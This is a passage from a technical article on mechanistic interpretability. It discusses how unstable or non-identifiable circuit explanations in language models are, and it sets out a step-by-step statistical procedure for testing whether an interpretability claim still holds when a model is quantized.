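The reply is right that different circuits don't imply different mechanisms, but it assumes that there is one circuit to converge on. Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates, which more data or a more exact method could in principle improve, from non-identifiability, where several explanations are valid, as in the small XOR networks, and would remain so even with unlimited data. They say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. The model may also do the task in different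 ways on different prompts, in which case a single circuit for the task would be an average over several mechanisms. The large variation in exact edge effects from prompt to prompt is compatible with this.

If the variation is sampling noise, the circuits should become more alike as the number of prompts grows. If the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts, circuits found on one kind of prompt should fail on the other. If several sets of edges are equally good, the circuits should still differ with more data but work on each other's prompts.

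Makou and colleagues made sure that their methods could detect a real difference in mechanism. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Six of the models learned to do both and passed a separate check, in which ablating attention heads broke only the copying and ablating MLPs broke only the recall.

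In those six, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. In the Pythia experiments, by contrast, the overlap was low but the circuits still worked on other bands, which suggests interchangeable sets of edges rather than separate mechanisms. The control is an easy case, though, because the two rules relied on different types of component. Two mechanisms that shared most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

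Some researchers argue that the model itself contains multiple explanations for the same behavior. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a subgraph that could do the name task with every other edge set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both got 100% of the answers right, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two combined. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many valid mechanisms for a task rather than a single one.

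The experiment shows that GPT-2 contains at least two nearly separate sets of edges that can each do the task alone, but not that the model normally uses both. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of choosing between the two names at random, even though the rest of the network still contained 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges. If the second subgraph were an independent route in the working model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

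The search method could also account for part of the result. It uses gradient descent to choose about 4% of more than 32,000 edges, which gives it a lot of freedom to find a combination that produces the right names. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can align an algorithm even with an untrained network. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would test for a similar problem. If it found accurate subgraphs there too, the 4.1% overlap would be better evidence about the search than about GPT-2.

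To find out whether a model has several independent routes to an answer, researchers would need to disable circuits in the full model, separately and together. Suppose two circuits overlap little and each does the task in isolation. If the model still answers correctly with either one disabled but fails with both disabled, it has two routes. If disabling either one alone makes it fail, the circuits are more likely two partial descriptions of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could establish that Pythia has several independent routes, and they describe their own results as consistent with such routes but not as a demonstration of them.

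## How to test whether a chosen level is stable

No published design tests every way an explanation can fail when the implementation changes. Duan ran no interventions, the recall experiments in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* included no circuit search, and Méloux and colleagues repeated their searches without changing the number format. Their designs can be combined into a six-step procedure.

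Suppose a researcher has studied an open model in FP16 that can name the capital of a given city's state. She has found eight directions at layer 12 that seem to encode which state the city is in. When she copies the activation along those directions from a prompt about Oakland into a prompt about Dallas, the model answers "Sacramento". She wants to know whether this also holds for the quantized model that users get.

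### Step 1: write down the claim

"The model represents the state" is too vague to fail. A testable version names the level, the inputs, the measurement and the tolerated error:

"The model stores a city's state along these eight directions at the last token of the city's name. On prompts of this form about 200 US cities, swapping the activation between two prompts makes the model output the capital of the other prompt's state. Changing the implementation lowers the share of correct swaps by less than 2 percentage points."

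The researcher should record the directions, the model file, the software versions and the rule for counting an answer as correct, so that someone else can repeat the test. For a monitor that tracks which state the model is working with, two more errors per hundred prompts may be acceptable.

This step prevents her from loosening the claim after she sees the results. A precise claim could still describe an artefact, since with a flexible enough map she could match an algorithm even to an untrained network. She should therefore fit the directions on one set of cities, test them on another, and repeat the fit on a copy of the model with random weights.

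### Step 2: measure the noise floor

Next she repeats the measurement on the unchanged FP16 model. An exact repeat, like Duan's comparison of a model with itself, mainly tests her code.

She can get a better floor from runs that differ only in ways she considers irrelevant. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested each of three formats (BF16, FP16 and FP32) under 12 runtime configurations and measured how much the accuracy, answer length and top token's probability varied.

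She needs to measure the noise floor for the quantity in her claim, because numerical noise doesn't affect all outputs equally. If two tokens share nearly all the probability, an error δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of one of them by about p(1 − p)δ. The same error therefore changes the probability about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* plots the spread of a token's probability against the probability itself, for several batch sizes and types of GPU.

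In the invented example, 940 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted capital in the first FP16 run. With a different batch size, 941 do, because two wrong swaps became right and one right swap became wrong. The floor is therefore three changed verdicts.

She also needs a positive control, a change that ought to break the claim. For example, she could add strong noise along the eight directions. If the share of correct swaps didn't fall, the test would be too insensitive to show that anything is stable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier design for measuring how inference optimizations affect the quality of a model's output. That earlier design included changes with known effects as well as a comparison of two samples from the same model.

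Measuring the noise floor keeps a researcher from blaming quantization for ordinary variation between runs. It can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as a bug in the library she uses to copy activations.

### Step 3: change one thing at a time

| Factor | Example of a change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 to BF16 or FP32 | Weights file, batch size and, where possible, kernels |
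| Quantizer | Plain INT4 rounding to four-bit GPTQ | Kernels, by converting the rounded weights back to FP16 |
| Kernel or batch | One prompt at a time to 32 at a time | Weights and number format |
| Rotation of the basis | A random rotation built into the weights | The function in exact arithmetic, with the eight directions rotated to match |
| Library | Research library to serving engine | Weights, number format and prompt tokens |

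Some of these changes are harder to interpret than they look. If the developer released the weights in BF16, running the model in FP32 makes the arithmetic more exact but can't restore digits the weights have already lost. Switching to a serving engine may also change the kernels and the batching. Before every run, Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked each model they loaded against a recorded full-precision result, which is an easy way to catch a wrong file or setting.

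Changing one factor at a time shows which factor is responsible for a drop, but it misses how factors interact. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized the residual stream at a single block to three bits, the models kept 0.1% of their accuracy at copying a repeated pattern. Rotating the stream before quantizing it raised that to 98%. Testing rotation alone in FP16 would have shown almost no effect, and testing three-bit quantization alone would have suggested that the models couldn't copy patterns at that precision.

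Testing every combination of five factors with two settings each takes 32 runs. A reasonable compromise is seven runs: the reference, one for each factor changed alone, and the complete configuration that users get. Many serving engines don't expose a model's activations, so the researcher may need to reproduce that last configuration in software that does.

### Step 4: re-run the interventions

Checking only whether the answers have changed is a weak test, because models can reach the same answers through different mechanisms. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kinds of patching experiments on six models that answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads in a middle or late layer wrote the result of the comparison. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the relevant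 information appeared much earlier and was spread over more components. A model and its INT8 copy are far more alike than a Qwen and a Llama, so their mechanisms are less likely to differ, but accuracy wouldn't show it if they did.

Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a model still uses the same method if the model would often stay accurate after switching methods. Suppose accuracy would stay within tolerance 95% of the time if the model kept its original method, and 80% of the time if it switched to a shortcut. If a researcher initially considers the two equally likely, seeing unchanged accuracy raises the probability that the model kept its method only from 50% to 54%.

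General measures of performance, such as perplexity, also have problems. Duan's INT6 version of Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity 4.0% higher than the original's when measured on short blocks of text, but 3.5% lower when measured with a sliding window. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that in 33 of 34 pairs of activation quantizers, the one with the higher perplexity also destroyed more knowledge. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on questions that required stored knowledge fell by 10–23%. Perplexity is therefore useful for choosing between quantizers, but not for deciding whether the damage is acceptable.

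Correlations don't establish causes, so she repeats the swaps in every configuration. In the quantized models she uses two kinds of donor activation. Donors from the quantized model show whether its own representation of the state still works, while donors from the FP16 model show whether its later layers can use a clean one. If the INT4 model gets 700 swaps right with its own activations and 900 with FP16 activations, much of the damage probably happens before layer 12.

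The swaps need controls too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two controls for patching attention heads. One takes the donor activation from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. As a control for the eight directions, she could swap eight random ones. She should also vary the type of intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by testing fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

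Re-running the interventions catches features that still correlate well but no longer affect the answer. It can miss a backup route that takes over only when the researcher disturbs the main one. It can also produce a false failure if the software rounds away the difference she is trying to copy, as happened in the FP8 circuit searches, so her own calculations should run in FP32.

### Working out whether a difference is real

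Suppose the swaps give the predicted answer 940 times out of 1,000 in FP16, 930 times in INT8 and 700 times in INT4. If the formats were tested on separate random samples, the standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ would be

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

For FP16 and INT8, the standard error of the difference is √(0.94 × 0.06/1000 + 0.93 × 0.07/1000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The observed difference is 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 3.2 points, so she can't tell INT8 from FP16. For INT4, the difference is 24 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the drop is clear.

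But she used the same 1,000 pairs of prompts in each format, and can compare the verdicts one by one:

| | Right in INT8 | Wrong in INT8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in FP16** | 926 | 14 | 940 |
| **Wrong in FP16** | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| **Total** | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The 982 pairs with the same verdict in both formats don't contribute to the difference. With b = 14 losses and c = 4 gains, the standard error is

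√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n,

or about 0.42 points. The interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.8 points. INT8 is now detectably worse than FP16, yet the whole interval lies within the tolerance of 2 points that she chose in step 1. She can report that the claim is stable to that tolerance, which the unpaired comparison couldn't establish.

Pairing helps because most prompts are either easy or hard in both formats. It helps less if rounding changes many verdicts in both directions. With 45 losses and 35 gains, the totals would still be 940 and 930, but the standard error would be 0.9 points and the result would again be inconclusive. The 80 changed verdicts, compared with three in the noise floor, would still show that the model behaved differently on individual prompts.

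A difference that isn't statistically significant is not evidence of stability. With only 15 pairs, even a fall from 94% to 70% would miss the usual threshold for significance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a design that instead uses equivalence tests, which check whether the difference falls within bounds set in advance.

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent, but pairs built from similar prompts may not be. If she made them by combining 100 base prompts with ten donors each, one awkward base prompt could cause ten failures. With a correlation of 0.3 between the ten differences in each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. The interval becomes −0.6 to 2.6 points, which is no longer within the tolerance. She can correct for this by resampling whole groups or by using the formulas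 for clustered errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which also recommends comparing models question by question.

### Step 5: derive the explanation again

So far she has used the same eight directions in every model. This tests whether the explanation, and any monitor built on it, transfers between models. To find out whether her method can still find a state variable in the quantized model, she has to fit new directions on that model's activations.

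Suppose the original directions produce 700 correct swaps in INT4 and refitted ones produce 910 on cities she didn't use for fitting. Then the model still represents the state at layer 12, but in slightly different directions, so her description holds but her monitor needs replacing. If the refitted directions also produce about 700, the information has probably been lost or moved to a form or place that eight directions at layer 12 can't capture. Refitting gives the method another chance to find an accidental match, so the random-weights control from step 1 applies again.

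For feature-level claims, the same comparison uses a frozen SAE and a retrained one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this design for pruned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, where the new SAEs are trained on the same text as the old ones. It also describes pruning the old SAE's weights instead of training a new one, which takes less compute.

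A frozen SAE can also reveal a problem before anyone retrains it. When Borobia and colleagues removed the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, the share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 1.1% to 7.7%, which might still look tolerable. But the average number of active features per token fell by more than half, from 11.4 to 4.5.

Comparing an old SAE with a new one requires a rule for matching their features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) compares the directions that the two SAEs use to rebuild the activations, then applies the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The shared feature ratio is the proportion of features with a close enough partner. One-to-one matching works badly when one SAE splits a feature of the other, such as one for Texas, into two. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) instead divides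 each feature's activity among several possible partners. Either rule needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on the FP16 model with different random seeds.

Circuits also need a baseline for how much they vary before the number format changes. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap searches is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. The average in their own experiments was 0.56, so many circuits would fail this test even without a change of format. If, for example, FP16 searches overlap by 0.56 with one another and by 0.54 with INT8 searches, quantization has added little variation. The next step is to run each circuit in the other model to see whether it works there.

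Rederiving the explanation can reveal that the quantized model mainly uses a route the original explanation doesn't mention. It can't show which of several equally good explanations is correct, and a method biased in FP16 will probably be biased in INT8 too.

### Step 6: degrade the model until the claim fails

A claim that passes at INT8 might fail with slightly coarser rounding, or survive much coarser rounding. A researcher can find out by repeating the test at INT7, INT6, INT5 and INT4. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error. In Duan's tests on Gemma-2-2B, the average error relative to the size of the weights was 1.2% at INT8, 2.4% at INT7, 4.9% at INT6, 10% at INT5 and 21% at INT4. Plotting the share of correct swaps against this error, rather than the number of bits, makes results from different quantizers easier to compare.

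Suppose INT7 gives 925 correct swaps, with 18 lost and 3 gained, and INT6 gives 900. The interval for the net loss at INT7 runs from 0.6 to 2.4 points, so it is unclear whether the loss is within tolerance. At INT6, the net loss is 4 points. She would report that the claim held down to INT8, was uncertain at INT7 and failed at INT6, for this quantizer and these prompts.

A researcher shouldn't stop at the first failure, because damage doesn't always increase smoothly, as Duan's perplexity figures for Gemma showed. Results can also change unevenly with the strength of an intervention. When Méloux and colleagues changed the amplitude of the noise used to corrupt prompts for GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an intermediate amplitude of about 0.2.

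This step catches explanations that pass only because the test was mild. It covers only the kind of damage applied, so an explanation that survives coarser weights may still fail with rounded activations or the sampling that Vaintrob recommends.

### Telling aligned error from random error

If the claim fails, she can find out whether the size of the rounding error explains the failure or whether its structure does. She records the change that quantization makes to the activations, replaces it with a substitute of the same size, and compares the damage:

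ratio = damage from the substitute / damage from the real error.

A ratio near 1 means that error of that size is enough to cause the failure. A ratio well below 1 means that the real error is aligned with something the model needs. In the example, INT4 loses 240 correct swaps. If the substitute loses only 60, the ratio is 0.25. (This doesn't mean that structure accounts for exactly three-quarters of the loss, because the effects of separate errors don't simply add up.)

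Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the real error with either Gaussian noise or the same error with its signs randomised. In their three-bit test, the noise left 68% of copying accuracy and the sign-randomised error left 70%, compared with 0.1% for the real error. Accuracy recovered steadily as they randomised more of the signs, which is good evidence that the joint pattern of signs was responsible for the loss.

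Gaussian noise is sometimes the harsher substitute for rounding error. With rotated four-bit activations, Llama-3.2-3B missed 227 of the 777 factual questions that it had answered correctly before. It missed 506 with Gaussian noise of the same overall size, and 242 with sign-randomised error. The sign-randomised result suggests that the real error did less harm than Gaussian noise because of how it was distributed across coordinates. A researcher who used only Gaussian noise might have missed this simpler explanation and concluded that the rounding was specially arranged to preserve facts.

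The crest factor, which is the largest value in an activation vector divided by the root mean square of all its values, is also a useful warning sign and takes little compute. In these experiments, the average crest factors were about 7 to 47 without rotation. After a full rotation, when the error behaved more like noise, they were 3.5–3.9, close to what a bell curve would give. A low crest factor is a reason to expect random error, but it doesn't replace testing, since Sathyanarayanan and Xu don't treat it as a predictor of benchmark scores.

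### What existing tools vary

Existing benchmarks and stability measures cover parts of this procedure, but none seems to test whether a finished explanation still holds when the number format changes.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find causal variables. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the benchmark, a circuit method's score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A variable-finding method is scored by changing the variable and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. These scores compare methods, but a researcher could use the same calculations to compare an FP16 circuit's performance in the FP16 and INT8 models. In the shared task, combining several methods and filtering out components with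 unstable effects improved the circuits.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, contains the mechanism and is no larger than necessary. One possible test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of randomly sampled circuits. If a circuit passed this test in FP16 and failed it in INT4, that would suggest the finding depends on numerical precision, but the tests assume one fixed model and circuit.

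*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals directly with stability. It repeatedly searches for a circuit after deleting random parts of the dataset, and leaves out components on which the searches don't agree enough. It guarantees that the resulting circuit won't change under dataset edits smaller than a stated amount, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes in the arithmetic.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) scores every edge instead of choosing which ones belong to a circuit. An edge's score is the change in performance when that edge is ablated, and Sun calculates the rank correlation between the scores for different versions of a task. For Gemma-2-2B, the task was adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 versions. At a cutoff of 0.6, these versions formed about five groups. Swapping the order of a longer and a shorter number could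 change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the two orders belonged to different groups.

This measure would be easy to adapt by treating FP16 and INT8 as two versions of the task. But Sun's graph of Gemma-2-2B has over 79,000 edges, and if most have almost no effect, their ranks will mostly reflect noise. The correlation between two FP16 runs on different prompts would show how much of the difference between FP16 and INT8 comes from that noise. The number of groups also depends on the cutoff. All 64 tasks formed one group at 0.4, and about 80% of the groups appeared as Sun raised the cutoff from 0.58 to 0.79.

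*PAHQ* comes closest to including a change of precision. For the name task in GPT-2, its match with the known circuit was 0.96 when the low-precision parts ran in 16 bits, 0.93 in 8 bits and 0.61 in 4 bits. But the goal of the search was still to explain the full-precision model.

### Cost, repeated tests and thresholds

The order of the steps matters because some need far more model runs than others. Each swap needs one run on the donor prompt and one on the altered prompt, so 1,000 swaps in seven configurations take about 14,000 runs. Measuring the exact effect of every edge takes two runs per edge for each prompt, according to Méloux and colleagues. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so measuring them all on 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs for a single configuration.

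A researcher can test the frozen explanation in every configuration and derive it again only for the reference and deployed ones. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) similarly recommends generating hypotheses with methods that need little compute and using more compute-intensive causal methods for firm claims about mechanisms. With attribution methods, she can also store each edge's score on each prompt, which takes about 130 MB for GPT-2 small in FP32. She can then draw 100 bootstrap samples from the stored scores and select a circuit from each without running the model again. This doesn't work for ACDC, which has to test the edges in sequence.

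The number of prompts needed is worth calculating before the experiment. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop would require about 9,500 pairs per format in an unpaired comparison but about 1,400 in a paired one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, can do this kind of calculation and account for two models' tendency to get the same questions wrong.

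Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If she makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Holm's method, which *evalci* applies, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The INT8 result in the example has a p-value of about 0.03 and wouldn't pass. For thousands of SAE features, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is more practical, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the features she flags.

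These corrections make differences harder to detect, so they favour a researcher who hopes to find none. If she claims that an explanation is stable in all seven configurations, she needs no correction, because the interval has to lie within the tolerance in each of them. She does need one if she tests many configurations and reports only those that passed.

Selecting the best layer is another hidden form of repeated testing. If layer 12 gave the best swaps out of 26 layers, a fair test compares its result with the best result expected by chance among 26 layers. The null test in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats the entire selection process after exchanging the labels within pairs. A result that beats this null is unlikely to come from selection alone, though it doesn't rule out that other heads would also work.

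The researcher should record the tolerance, the cutoffs and the list of configurations before the main runs, using a small pilot on separate prompts if she needs one to set them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did this for five attempts to repair or explain the damage from activation rounding. The attempts included keeping the affected heads at eight bits and protecting the directions to which the loss was most sensitive, and none met its criterion.
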